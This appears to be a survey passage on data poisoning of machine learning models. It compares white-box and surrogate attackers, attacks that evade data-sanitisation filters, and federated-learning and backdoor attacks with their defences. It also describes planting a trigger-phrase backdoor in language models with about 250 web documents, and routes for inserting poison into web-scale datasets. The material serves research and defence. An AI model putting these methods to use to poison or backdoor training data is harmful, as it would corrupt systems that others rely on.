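Suppose the angle θ between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients is 60 degrees, so its cosine is 0.5, and the victim's gradient has length 4. A change of size 1 raises the victim's loss by 4 for a white-box attacker, but by only 2 for an attacker using the surrogate. The surrogate attacker needs a change of size 2 to match the white-box attacker, which may be easier to notice. In general, the surrogate attacker needs 1/cos θ times the change, or five times as much at a cosine of 0.2. At a cosine of 0, no amount of change helps, and at a negative cosine the poison lowers the victim's loss.

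The factor of two is a rule of thumb, because the derivation treats the loss as linear, which is reasonable only for small changes. A real attack takes many steps, and the angle between the gradients can change along the way. The attacker may also be unable to double the change, for instance because a pixel cannot be brighter than white.

### What governs transfer in poisoning

The last formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify. The length of the victim's gradient depends only on the victim, and the cosine depends on how well the surrogate matches the victim. The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on different samples of similar data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may build poison around a quirk that the surrogate learned from its sample and that the victim's model does not share.

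All three factors are related to regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes a model's output change more smoothly. Demontis and colleagues tested four kinds of classifier, each with weak and strong regularisation, on telling handwritten 8s from 9s. The victims had 500 clean training images. The surrogate attacker knew that the victim used pixels as features, but did not know the victim's training data or classifier type and could not query it. The table shows the victim's percentage test error when poison made up 20 percent of the training data. The last two columns give the results for the most and least harmful of eight surrogates. An RBF support vector machine can separate classes with a curved boundary.

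| Victim | No attack | White-box | Most harmful surrogate | Least harmful surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine, weak regularisation | 4 | 34 | 41 | 10 |
| Linear support vector machine, strong | 4 | 9 | 26 | 5 |
| Logistic regression, weak | 4 | 31 | 37 | 8 |
| Logistic regression, strong | 5 | 28 | 26 | 6 |
| Ridge classifier, weak | 5 | 32 | 34 | 8 |
| Ridge classifier, strong | 5 | 32 | 31 | 7 |
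| RBF support vector machine, weak | 3 | 37 | 42 | 4 |
| RBF support vector machine, strong | 3 | 14 | 13 | 4 |

For five of the eight victims, the best surrogate did more harm than the white-box attack. The formula cannot explain this, because a cosine is never greater than 1. A gradient gives the best small step, but it doesn't show where many steps will end. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a white-box attacker, who maximizes the victim's own uneven loss, can get stuck at a low local maximum that a smoother surrogate would lead past.

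These results show only that the white-box attack in this experiment was not the strongest one available, not that knowing less helps an attacker. A white-box attacker can also train surrogates, test the resulting poison on a copy of the victim and keep whatever works best.

The "most harmful surrogate" column also overstates what a surrogate attacker could expect to achieve, because the attacker would not know in advance which surrogate to choose. A poor choice could make the attack almost useless. Poison prepared on strongly regularised logistic regression raised the error of the strongly regularised linear support vector machine to 26 percent, but raised the error of the weakly regularised RBF support vector machine only from 3 to 4 percent. Demontis and colleagues advise matching the surrogate's regularisation to the victim's. Knowing how strongly the victim is regularised could therefore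 help a poisoner considerably.

Gradient alignment was a weak predictor of how well poisoning attacks transferred from surrogate to victim. Across surrogate-victim pairs, its correlation with the ratio of surrogate-attack error to white-box error was 0.31, so it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. For evasion attacks on the same digits, the correlation was 0.91. Low variability in the surrogate's loss, which helped evasion attacks, mattered less for poisoning. For support vector machine surrogates, higher variability even went with better transfer.

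On a face-recognition task, choosing a surrogate was less risky. Poison made with strongly regularised logistic regression raised error rates for the same eight kinds of victim model from between 13 and 17 percent to between 35 and 46 percent. White-box attacks raised them to between 28 and 46 percent.

Transfer between simple models and neural networks was much weaker. In the digit experiment, no surrogate raised a convolutional network's error above 11 percent or a random forest's above 6 percent. All the surrogates were simpler models, so the experiment does not show how well poison prepared on a surrogate network would transfer. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison prepared on logistic regression had no effect on their convolutional network, and that poison prepared on the network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips did. But the spam-filter poison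 lost almost none of its effect when transferred between two linear classifiers.

### Clean-label attacks and several surrogates

Targeted clean-label attacks depend more heavily on knowing the victim's model. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) ran published attacks under common conditions because the original papers had used such different set-ups. In one test, the victim kept a pre-trained feature extractor fixed and trained only a final classifier on CIFAR-10 images. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded in about 85 percent of trials when the attacker knew the feature extractor, but in fewer than 10 percent when the victim used a different one. The success rate of the feature collision attack fell from about 22 percent to 7 percent.

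The size of these drops is understandable, because feature collision matches the features of two photographs only as one particular network computes them. In another network, the poison may have the features of an ordinary dog photograph.

An attacker can reduce this dependence by preparing poison on several surrogates at once, an ensemble, so that it does not rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. Zhu's transferable clean-label attack does this. The gradient formula shows why it can work. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the victim's. Half of each gradient then lies along the victim's direction, and a part of length 0.87 lies across it. If the crosswise parts are unrelated, they partly cancel when the attacker averages *k* surrogates, while the useful parts do not. The cosine of the averaged gradient becomes

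$$\cos\theta_k = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 + 0.75/k}}$$

With one surrogate, the cosine is 0.5, so the attacker needs twice the white-box change. With four, the cosine is 0.76 and the attacker needs only about 1.3 times the white-box change. If all four surrogates err in the same direction, their errors don't cancel and the cosine stays at 0.5. An attacker therefore gains more from varied surrogates than from similar ones.

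Earlier work on evasion improved transfer by averaging gradients over several models. Demontis and colleagues argue that one strongly regularised surrogate can have a similar effect with less computation. This is doubtful as general advice for poisoners, because in their own poisoning experiments the best surrogate usually matched the victim's regularisation.

Defenders can use several surrogates to test a model. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) recommends at least three, including one that responds to inputs much as the model does and one that responds quite differently, as measured by a similarity score between 0 and 1. The proposal mainly concerns evasion, and the paper reports no experiments. Demontis and colleagues found a weak link between alignment and transfer in poisoning, which is a reason to test the proposal before using it to estimate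 poisoning risk.

### A backdoor at three access levels

In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested one backdoor attack at all three access levels. They poisoned 0.01 percent of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is five images. When the poisoned samples had false labels, the attack on a ResNet-18 succeeded 99.4 percent of the time in the white-box setting and 99.9 percent in both the gray-box and black-box settings.

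Knowledge mattered more when the attacker used a convolutional surrogate against a transformer, which has a very different design. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate against one transformer fell from 99.9 percent in the white-box setting to 93.5 percent in the gray-box setting and 92.7 percent in the black-box setting. When the poisoned samples had correct labels, the rates were 97.3, 91.2 and 90.2 percent. Most of the drop came between the white-box and gray-box settings, when the attacker stopped using the victim's architecture.

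Attacks made with less knowledge sometimes reduced ordinary accuracy more. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 lost 0.1 points of ordinary accuracy under the white-box version of the false-label attack and 3.0 points under the black-box version. A developer might notice the second drop but not the first. The pattern reversed on TinyImageNet, where the same network lost 7.6 points under the white-box version and 5.1 under the black-box version.

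The three levels of attacker knowledge differ less than their names suggest. Feng and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the architecture and the kind of data, but has a much smaller dataset than the victim and does not know the victim's final weights. Under the stricter definitions discussed earlier, this is gray-box knowledge, so the experiment does not test the attacker who knows most.

### Continual learning

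In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks and has to avoid forgetting the earlier ones. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) studies an attacker who poisons later tasks to make the model forget the first. The attacker makes small changes to images from the later tasks and leaves their labels correct. The changes are chosen to push the model's weights in roughly the same direction as falsely labelled examples from the first task would.

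The white-box attacker has the model's current weights and the data for the first task. The gray-box attacker has neither, but knows the architecture and trains a surrogate on similar data. The black-box attacker does not know the architecture either. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on the first task after the attacker poisoned 5 percent of the data for each of the last two tasks. The first three methods protect weights that matter for old tasks, and deep generative replay trains on artificial copies of old examples. The last column gives results for a simpler attack that inserts first-task images with false labels into the later tasks.

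| Learning method and dataset | No attack | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation, rotated MNIST | 63.2 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation, rotated MNIST | 64.8 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 32.4 |
| Synaptic intelligence, rotated MNIST | 54.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| Deep generative replay, rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
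| Deep generative replay, split SVHN (house numbers) | 71.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |
| Deep generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |

On rotated MNIST, each loss of knowledge made the attack a little weaker, and the black-box attacker did roughly half to two-thirds as much damage as the white-box attacker. On the other two datasets, the black-box attacker did slightly more damage than the white-box one, but the margins of error are large enough that this could be chance. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 3 percent poison, none of the three attackers reduced accuracy by much more than three points.

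Flipping labels did far more damage than the white-box attack on all six rows, even though it requires no knowledge of the model. It requires examples from the first task and the ability to assign false labels, which the PACOL attacker does not have. In this experiment, control over labels helped the attacker much more than access to the weights. Liu and Ditzler designed PACOL for attackers who cannot change labels or who don't want to leave false ones that a defender could find.

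### Full and partial knowledge in federated learning

A federated attacker can often estimate what it does not know. In the earlier example, the tenth client needed to know the sum of the other nine updates, 0.9, to bring the average to −0.1. Suppose it does not know that sum. It first trains honestly on its own data and gets an update of +0.12. It assumes the other nine updates will be similar, estimates their sum as 9 × 0.12 = 1.08, and sends −1 − 1.08 = −2.08. The average is then (0.9 − 2.08) / 10, or about −0.12, which is close to the target of −0.1.

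*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) compares attackers with full and partial knowledge. The partial-knowledge attacker sees only the data and updates of the clients it controls, and uses those clients' honest updates to estimate everyone else's. It could still greatly increase a model's error, even when the server combined updates using rules meant to resist malicious ones. Attackers who saw every client's update generally did more damage.

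*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) sorts attackers into four types by whether they know the other clients' updates and whether they know the server's rule for combining them. The rule is harder to guess from a client's own data than the updates are. Suppose the server discards any update larger than 0.5 in either direction. A malicious client that knows this can send −0.5, which lowers the ten-client average to 0.04. One that doesn't know may send −2.08, which the server discards, so the average of the other nine stays at 0.1. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed attacks that work without knowledge of the rule by keeping malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other.

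### When access to the data matters more

An attacker may not need to know anything about a language model to poison it if the model is trained on text from the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, while 100 did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

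If the number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same as the training dataset grows, a larger dataset gives little protection and offers more places to insert them. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. As with Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor, the attacker did not need a gradient or a surrogate model.

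The result covers only models much smaller than the leading commercial ones and one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which does little harm. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, for example, might need more documents, and later safety training might weaken it.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get data into such a training set. It is the source of the expired-domain attack on LAION-400M described earlier, which Liu and Ditzler say costs less than $60. It also shows that an attacker could edit Wikipedia articles shortly before the site makes the copies that AI developers download, leaving moderators too little time to undo the edits. This attack requires knowing when Wikipedia will copy each article, which is partly predictable, but requires no knowledge of the model.

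Both routes require knowledge of how developers collect data. Keeping a model's architecture and weights secret does not prevent either of them. A company can block the expired-domain attack by checking that each downloaded image still matches the one originally listed.

### Why guarantees assume a white-box attacker

Even if many real attackers know little about the model, defenders design against one who knows everything when they want a certificate, a proof that no poison set within stated limits can change a particular prediction. In the two-level formulation, the defender has to show that the prediction stays the same for every *P* in 𝒫, the collection of poison sets the attacker can place.

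In the averaging model, suppose a system raises an alarm if *w*\* exceeds 11.5, and an attacker can add one example no larger than 20 to nine clean examples of 10. The largest *w*\* the attacker can produce is 11, by adding 20, so no attacker with this budget can trigger the alarm. An attacker who does not know the clean data might add 15 and get only 10.5, but the proof already covers that choice. A proof against the best-informed attacker therefore also holds against any attacker who knows less and has the same capabilities.

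A guarantee that relies on the attacker's ignorance can fail when the attacker learns more. If the defender set the alarm at 10.8 on the assumption that the attacker would choose 15, the guarantee would fail as soon as someone learned enough to choose 20. Attackers can learn more from queries, leaks or published documentation, and the defender may not find out. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* therefore assumes a white-box attacker.

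Testing a model with a white-box attack provides weaker assurance than a certificate, because it measures only the damage from one attack, and a different attack may do more. Muñoz-González et al. and Demontis et al. both describe such tests as giving upper bounds on the damage, but in the digit experiment, one victim's error rose to 9 percent under the white-box attack and to 26 percent under an attack prepared on a surrogate.

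A certificate can be pessimistic because the defender has to allow for the most harmful poison set, even if no realistic attacker could find it. The defender may therefore be unable to certify predictions that are safe in practice.

A proof that assumes the attacker has full knowledge also does not protect against an attacker who can do more than the proof allows. In the example, an attacker who can add two examples with value 20 instead of one raises *w*\* to (90 + 40) / 11, or about 11.8, and sets off the alarm.

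## Why impact and stealth pull against each other

The alarm in the last example goes off only after poison has moved the average. A defender can also inspect the data before training, and a value of 20 among nine values of 10 is easy to spot. A value of 12 would attract less attention, but it would raise the average only to 10.2. Many poisoning attacks involve this conflict between doing damage and looking normal, and its severity depends on what the defender checks.

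### Measuring stealth against a particular check

| Check | What the defender examines | Measure of stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier test | each training example | share of the poison that survives a filter set to remove, say, 5 percent of clean examples |
| Validation | accuracy on clean data | drop in accuracy, compared with the usual variation between clean models |
| Update test | size and direction of each client's update | size relative to honest updates, and angle to them |
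| Human review | a sample of the examples | share of poison examples that reviewers flag, compared with the share of clean examples they flag |
| Model inspection | the trained model | how well a suspicion score separates poisoned models from clean ones |

These measures have to account for false alarms, because a filter that removes every example also removes all the poison. One measure that does is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For model inspection, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

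The number of test examples limits how small a drop in accuracy validation can detect. If a model is 95 percent accurate, its measured accuracy on 2,000 random examples has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so an attack that lowers accuracy by half a point is hard to distinguish from chance.

An attack can pass one check and fail another. In the earlier ten-client example, where honest clients sent +0.1, the malicious update of −1.9 would fail tests of both size and direction. An update of −0.1 would pass the size test but fail the direction test.

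### One extreme point or many mild ones

Suppose a training set contains 100 clean points with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker wants to raise the average by 0.3. Adding *k* points of value *v* gives an average of *kv*/(100 + *k*), so the attacker needs

$$k \ge \frac{30}{v - 0.3}$$

The table shows how many points this takes, and what remains if the defender removes everything beyond 3.

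| Value of each poison point | Points needed | Points left after the filter | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 150 | 0.30 |

An attacker who knows the cut-off uses twelve points at 3. An attacker who is unsure of it and cautiously places points at 2 needs eighteen, while one who guesses 4 loses all nine points because they exceed the cut-off. The number needed grows quickly as the points' values get smaller, and no number of points at 0.3 or below is enough.

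The defender could lower the cut-off, but that would remove clean data too. If the clean points follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 1 removes about 32 of them. The attacker then has fewer clean points to outweigh and needs only 30 poisoned points, instead of 43, at 1.

Other checks would catch the twelve points at 3. A defender would expect fewer than one of 100 clean points to exceed 2.5, so counting the high values would reveal the attack. The defender could also test the average. For 112 clean points, it would fall within 0.19 of zero about 95 percent of the time, so an average of 0.32 is suspicious. Spreading the poison over more points does not help against this test, because the test measures the effect the attacker wants. However, the defender has to know what the average should be, and a model with many weights rarely has such a simple reference value.

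### Adding a penalty for detectability

In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Christopher Frederickson and colleagues started from an existing attack on LASSO, a kind of linear regression that selects features by setting the weights of other features to zero. Like the gradient attacks described earlier, it moves a poison point step by step, until it reaches the edge of a permitted region, which the attacker chooses. If the region is wide, the point can end up far from the clean data.

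They tested the attack on three public datasets: e-mails labelled as spam or legitimate, credit applications, and the votes of 435 members of the United States House of Representatives in 1984. For each dataset, they mixed two attack points with 40 legitimate ones and scored them with four outlier detectors:

- A distance threshold measures how far a point is from its nearest neighbour.
- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data.
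- An isolation forest measures how few splits of a decision tree separate a point from the rest.
- The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data is around a point and around its neighbours.

The first three detectors gave the attack points the highest scores on every dataset.

The researchers then replaced the attacker's objective *W*, which is the model's loss, with

$$W' = W - \phi\, \Lambda(x_c)$$

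Here *x*_c is the poison point, Λ measures how much it looks like an outlier, and φ sets the weight of that penalty. In the experiments, Λ was zero while the point stayed within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbour and infinite beyond it, so the distance controlled the trade-off and φ had no effect. A smoother penalty tended to leave the point stuck at a poor local maximum. With the distance set to 1, the attack points in nearly all cases no longer received the highest outlier scores.

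The experiment used a toy dataset of 50 clean points in two dimensions and averaged results over 50 runs. Without a filter, one attack point cut accuracy from 96.1 to 87.8 percent. When the defender rejected points more than 1, 3 or 5 units from their nearest neighbour, accuracy fell only to 94.1, 94.2 and 93.9 percent. The filters prevented about three-quarters of the accuracy loss. If the attacker's chosen distance was greater than the defender's, the filter removed the point and the attack had no effect.

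Frederickson and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is better for the defender in this case, although it would also reject genuine data that has changed over time. But the three accuracies are almost the same, so they give the defender little reason to prefer a limit of 1 to a limit of 5. On the three real datasets, outlier scores generally rose as the attacker allowed a greater distance from the clean data. The researchers did not report the model's accuracy on those datasets, so it is unclear how much damage the attacker gave up by staying close.

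They also claim that, for equal damage, an attack is easier to detect when the learner is more robust, meaning less affected by small changes in the training data. They illustrate the claim with a conceptual diagram and cite examples from evasion research, but do not test it experimentally.

The 100-point example shows that the claim does not always hold. The median is more robust than the average because a single point hardly moves it, however extreme the point is. If the clean data is normal, an attacker needs about 24 points to raise the median by 0.3, but those points can have any values above 0.3. The attacker can place them all at 0.5, where an outlier filter is unlikely to remove them. Raising the average by the same amount with points at 0.5 takes 150 points.

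### Poison points that make one another look normal

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters at once. Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. The five filters each remove a different kind of example:

- examples far from the average of their class
- examples far from that average along the line that joins the two class averages
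- examples that a model trained on all the data fits poorly
- examples that lie outside the main directions in which the data varies
- examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour

Each filter removed 5 percent of the data in each class, and the attacker added poison equal to at most 3 percent of the clean data. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, but not which filter the defender would use. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged an attack by its result against the filter that limited it most.

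With 3 percent poison, their strongest attack raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3 to 24 percent on a spam dataset and from 12 to 29 percent on film reviews. Another of their attacks raised it from 1 to 8 percent on photographs of dogs and fish. The filters could remove more examples than the attacker added, but they discarded clean examples and kept much of the poison.

The attack got past some filters by placing the poison points close together, since a nearest-neighbour filter looks for isolated examples. The researchers prove that this clustering need not reduce the damage if the victim is a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression model. Their proof assumes that the filter's permitted region for each class is fixed and convex (without dents or holes). Under that assumption, any model that an attacker can produce with a varied set of poison points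 can also be produced with copies of just two points, one from each class. Removing exact duplicates would not reliably stop this, because the copies could differ slightly.

Clustering does not help against the two filters based on class averages, because 3 percent of the data cannot move those averages far. Against these filters, the attacker looks for the most harmful points the filters allow, as the attacker in the 100-point example did by choosing 3.

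An earlier attack failed against the filter that removes poorly fitted examples, because its poison points fitted the trained model badly. It raised the error on the spam dataset only to 10.0 percent. The new attack first picks a harmful model for the victim to learn, then searches only for poison points that this model would fit well. If training moves the victim close to the harmful model, the victim also fits the poison points well, so the filter is less likely to remove them.

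The attacks had little effect on a set of handwritten 1s and 7s. Earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues had proved that the two filters based on class averages protect this dataset against any attack when the attacker can add only a little poison. Without the filter that measures distance along the line joining the class averages, 1 percent poison raised the error from 0.7 to 4 percent. Poison points far along that line are especially useful for confusing the two classes, and the filter limits how far along it they can lie.

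Koh and colleagues considered only automated checks. Their attacks might not pass human review, because the poisoned e-mails are lists of word counts that may not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

They also found evidence against the claim about robust learners. Stronger regularisation limits the effect of any single example, yet the same poison generally caused more errors as the defender increased regularisation. This happened with the filter that measures distance from the class average, so the poison was equally visible at every regularisation strength. They explain that a strongly regularised model is less able to fit the small share of poison points.

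### Many mild points in regression

Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Some learn from sensors, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one sensor may be able to compromise many identical ones at little extra cost. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that such an attacker will often prefer to change more points by smaller amounts. They treat damage and detectability as competing objectives and combine them in one formula:

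$$\max_P \; \alpha\, L(w^*;\, V) - (1 - \alpha)\, R(P)$$

The first term is the trained model's error on validation data, and *R* is the risk of detection. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values give more weight to stealth. The researchers rescaled both terms because, without rescaling, the risk term dominated and the poison jumped from far outside the clean data to well inside it as soon as α fell below 1.

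They calculate *R* from two lines, one standard deviation above and one below the regression line for the clean data. The standard deviation here is that of the clean data's prediction errors. *R* is the product of the poison's average squared distances from these two lines. For a single point *u* standard deviations from the clean regression line, it is proportional to

$$(u^2 - 1)^2$$

This is 1 on the regression line, 0 at one standard deviation, 9 at two and 64 at three. The risk term therefore draws the poison towards places where clean points are common but where it can still pull the line. (The accompanying text describes the function as penalising points near the two outer lines, but in the formula the penalty is smallest there.)

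The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacks targeted linear regression on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, and small neural networks on the loan and heart disease datasets. Poison made up as much as 45 percent of the training data.

Without a defence, the error rose with α, so stealth did reduce the damage. The researchers then tested three defences. TRIM repeatedly retrains the model on the examples with the smallest errors, SEVER removes examples with unusual gradients, and Huber regression gives less weight to large errors. They measured the benefit of each as

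$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{E_{\text{no defence}} - E_{\text{defence}}}{E_{\text{no defence}}}$$

where *E* is the error on test data. If the error is 0.20 without a defence and 0.25 with one, the gain is −25 percent. When the attacker gave most weight to stealth (α = 0.1), most of the gains were negative, so the victim would have done better without any defence. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15 percent of the data.

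Part of this harm may come from how the researchers configured the defences. Some defences need a rejection rate, which the researchers set at 40 percent of the examples regardless of the share of poison. With 5 percent poison, such a defence discards at least 35 clean examples out of every 100, even if it finds all the poison. A defender who expected less poison would choose a lower rate and lose less clean data, but might miss a larger attack.

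### BayesClean

Defences that reject points with large errors can also fail because poison shifts the model they use to measure those errors. With enough poison, the regression line moves so far that clean points can have larger errors than poison points. In a synthetic example, the TRIM defence began to miss some poison points once they made up about 24 percent of the data, even though the defender had given it their exact number.

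Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression. This model gives a variance for every prediction as well as the prediction itself:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \text{estimated noise in the data} + \text{uncertainty about the weights}$$

Poison that disagrees with the clean data raises the noise estimate and so widens the model's range of plausible values. BayesClean accepts points near their predicted value, flags those somewhat farther away and rejects the rest. The defender does not need trusted data or an estimate of the share of poison.

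BayesClean performed about as well as other defences when there was little poison, and better than most when poison exceeded 20 to 30 percent, including against stealthy attacks. On the neural networks, it also helped most when there was a lot of stealthy poison. DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of trusted examples, also did well except on house prices.

BayesClean may discard a lot of clean data. In the experiments, it rejected flagged points too, so it kept only points within half a standard deviation of their predicted values. If the clean data were normally distributed around the predictions with that standard deviation, BayesClean would keep only about 38 percent of it. The exact rule is uncertain because the printed formula compares the size of a point's value, rather than its distance from the prediction, with a limit.

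BayesClean also measures distances from a model trained on the poisoned data, so enough poison should eventually mislead it too. The attacker in these tests did not know which defence the victim used. An attacker who knew BayesClean's rule could try to keep every poison point within the accepted range.

### Avoiding detection and surviving repair

A defender who finds no sign of a backdoor can still try to remove one as a precaution. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) therefore compares how easily a defender can detect a backdoor with how well it survives attempts to remove it. The defender has a small set of trusted images and will accept losing up to two percentage points of accuracy.

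The defender repairs a model by training it further on the trusted images, keeping its weights close to their old values while changing how it represents each class internally. The researchers count a model as repaired if the trigger then works at most 5 percent of the time. To detect a backdoor, the defender searches for a pattern that makes the original model give a particular wrong answer but leaves the repaired model's predictions correct.

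The table shows the results for the BadNets attack.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Backdoor success (%) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93 | 0.96 |

Adding poison made the BadNets attack easier to detect because every poisoned image carries the same trigger, so extra images strengthen the association that the detector looks for. In the 100-point example, the attacker spread the same total damage over more points, which made each one milder and helped the attacker avoid detection.

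Extra images also made the backdoor harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, repair lowered accuracy by about one point when the attacker had used 10 images and by nearly two when the attacker had used 2,000. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair. Trusted images equal to 1 percent of the training set were enough to repair models poisoned by any of the six published attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, and 2.5 percent was enough on ImageNet. CLIP, a larger model that learns from images and text, was harder to repair, but the defender could still reliably detect that it contained a backdoor.

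The trade-off is less clear once an attack works nearly every time. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC stopped rising substantially at that point, so an attacker might use more images to survive repair without much more risk from this detector. The ImageNet results are rough because the researchers trained only three models per setting.

An attacker who controlled the whole training process did better with a backdoor placed in a small random part of the model's weights. The trigger still worked at least 75 percent of the time after repair, while the AUC was no higher than 0.66. The researchers designed this attack around a weakness in their own repair method, so knowledge of the defence may have contributed to its success. But they also designed a data poisoning attack that split the trigger into pieces to get past their defences. It survived repair at least 35 percent of the time but was easy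 to detect. Control over the weights therefore seems to have helped beyond any benefit from knowing the defence.

### Small deviations in many weights

A malicious client in federated learning can spread its changes over the model's weights, much as a data poisoner spreads them over examples. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) reports that limited changes to many parameters can disrupt distributed learning or plant a backdoor, and that its attack evaded every defence that existed at the time.

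Such changes can pass a test of size. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights, and honest updates to each weight have a standard deviation of 0.01. An honest update is then about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 away from the average honest update. If a malicious client sends the average update with 0.01 added to every weight, its update is also at a distance of 1, so the test can't distinguish it from a typical honest update.

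However, honest clients' deviations are random and largely cancel when the server averages them, whereas malicious clients' coordinated deviations add up. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and all push the same way, they shift every weight by 0.002 per round, or by 0.2 over 100 rounds if nothing counteracts the shift. Random variation among the 80 honest clients would typically move a weight by only about 0.009 in that time. In practice, the honest clients' training would counteract some of the shift, because their updates respond to the changed model.

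Checking the direction of each client's deviation from the average could catch this simple version of the attack. The malicious clients all deviate in the same direction, whereas independent honest deviations in 10,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. But honest clients with similar data may also deviate in similar directions, so a strict test could exclude them too.

### What knowledge and a larger budget are worth

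In the 100-point example, an attacker with *k* points and a filter that removes everything beyond *t* can raise the average by at most

$$\frac{k\,t}{100 + k}$$

With three points and a cut-off of 3, this is only 0.09, so the attacker cannot reach 0.3 even with full knowledge of the defence. With twelve points, the attacker reaches 0.32 by using the exact cut-off but only 0.21 by staying at 2. With eighteen points, staying at 2 is enough to reach 0.3. A larger budget can therefore make up for not knowing the defence precisely.

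Overestimating the cut-off is usually a worse mistake than underestimating it. Suppose an attacker with twelve points thinks cut-offs of 3 and 4 are equally likely. Placing the points at 4 raises the average by 0.43 if the cut-off is 4 and has no effect if it is 3, for an expected rise of 0.21. Placing them at 3 raises the average by 0.32 with either cut-off.

More poison can also weaken the filter. Suppose the defender does not know the clean mean and standard deviation, and so calculates both from the poisoned data. With nine poison points at 4, the mean becomes 0.33 and the standard deviation 1.46. A filter that removes everything more than three standard deviations above the mean then has a cut-off of about 4.7, so it keeps all nine points, which a fixed cut-off of 3 would have removed.

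Something similar can happen with the handwritten 1s and 7s. Koh and colleagues barely affected the classifier with 3 percent poison, but they report that an earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues raised its error by 39 percentage points with 30 percent poison. That attack moved the class averages that the filter relied on.

Uncertainty about the victim's training can also make an attack less effective. Koh and colleagues prepared attacks on the spam classifier for one strength of regularisation and tested them on a victim that used a tenth of that strength. With the filter that measures distance from the class average, one attack still produced 22 percent error, while another produced less than 10 percent. The filter that removes poorly fitted examples was more effective against all their attacks when the victim used a different loss function or training algorithm, because the attacker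 could less accurately predict which points the victim's model would fit. An attacker who works from a surrogate faces the same uncertainty and, as the gradient formula showed, may also need larger changes to do the same damage.

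## Whether white-box attacks are easier to detect and trace than transferred ones

An attacker who works from a surrogate may need larger changes than a white-box attacker to do the same damage, which should make a transferred attack easier to notice. However, white-box attacks might be easier to detect and trace, because full knowledge lets an attacker strengthen the poison, and acquiring that knowledge may leave records inside the victim's organisation. Zhao and colleagues say that detection and accountability are harder in federated learning because malicious participants can inject poisoned data without direct access to the shared model, but their survey deliberately leaves out defences and lists no experiments among its contributions.

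Detection means noticing that poisoning occurred, traceback means finding the examples or clients that caused it, and attribution means identifying who did it. An attack can be easy to detect and still hard to attribute. Suppose an online shop detects that someone has poisoned its review-scoring model to favour one brand, and traces the poisoning to 300 training reviews. If all 300 came from throwaway accounts, the shop may never learn who wrote them.

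### What evidence each kind of attack leaves

The evidence depends first on what the attacker altered.

| What the attacker alters | What may remain | What the investigator may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | the stored examples and records of their sources | earlier versions of a page or picture that someone has since changed |
| Updates in federated learning | each client's updates, if the server keeps them | the client's own data, which the server never receives |
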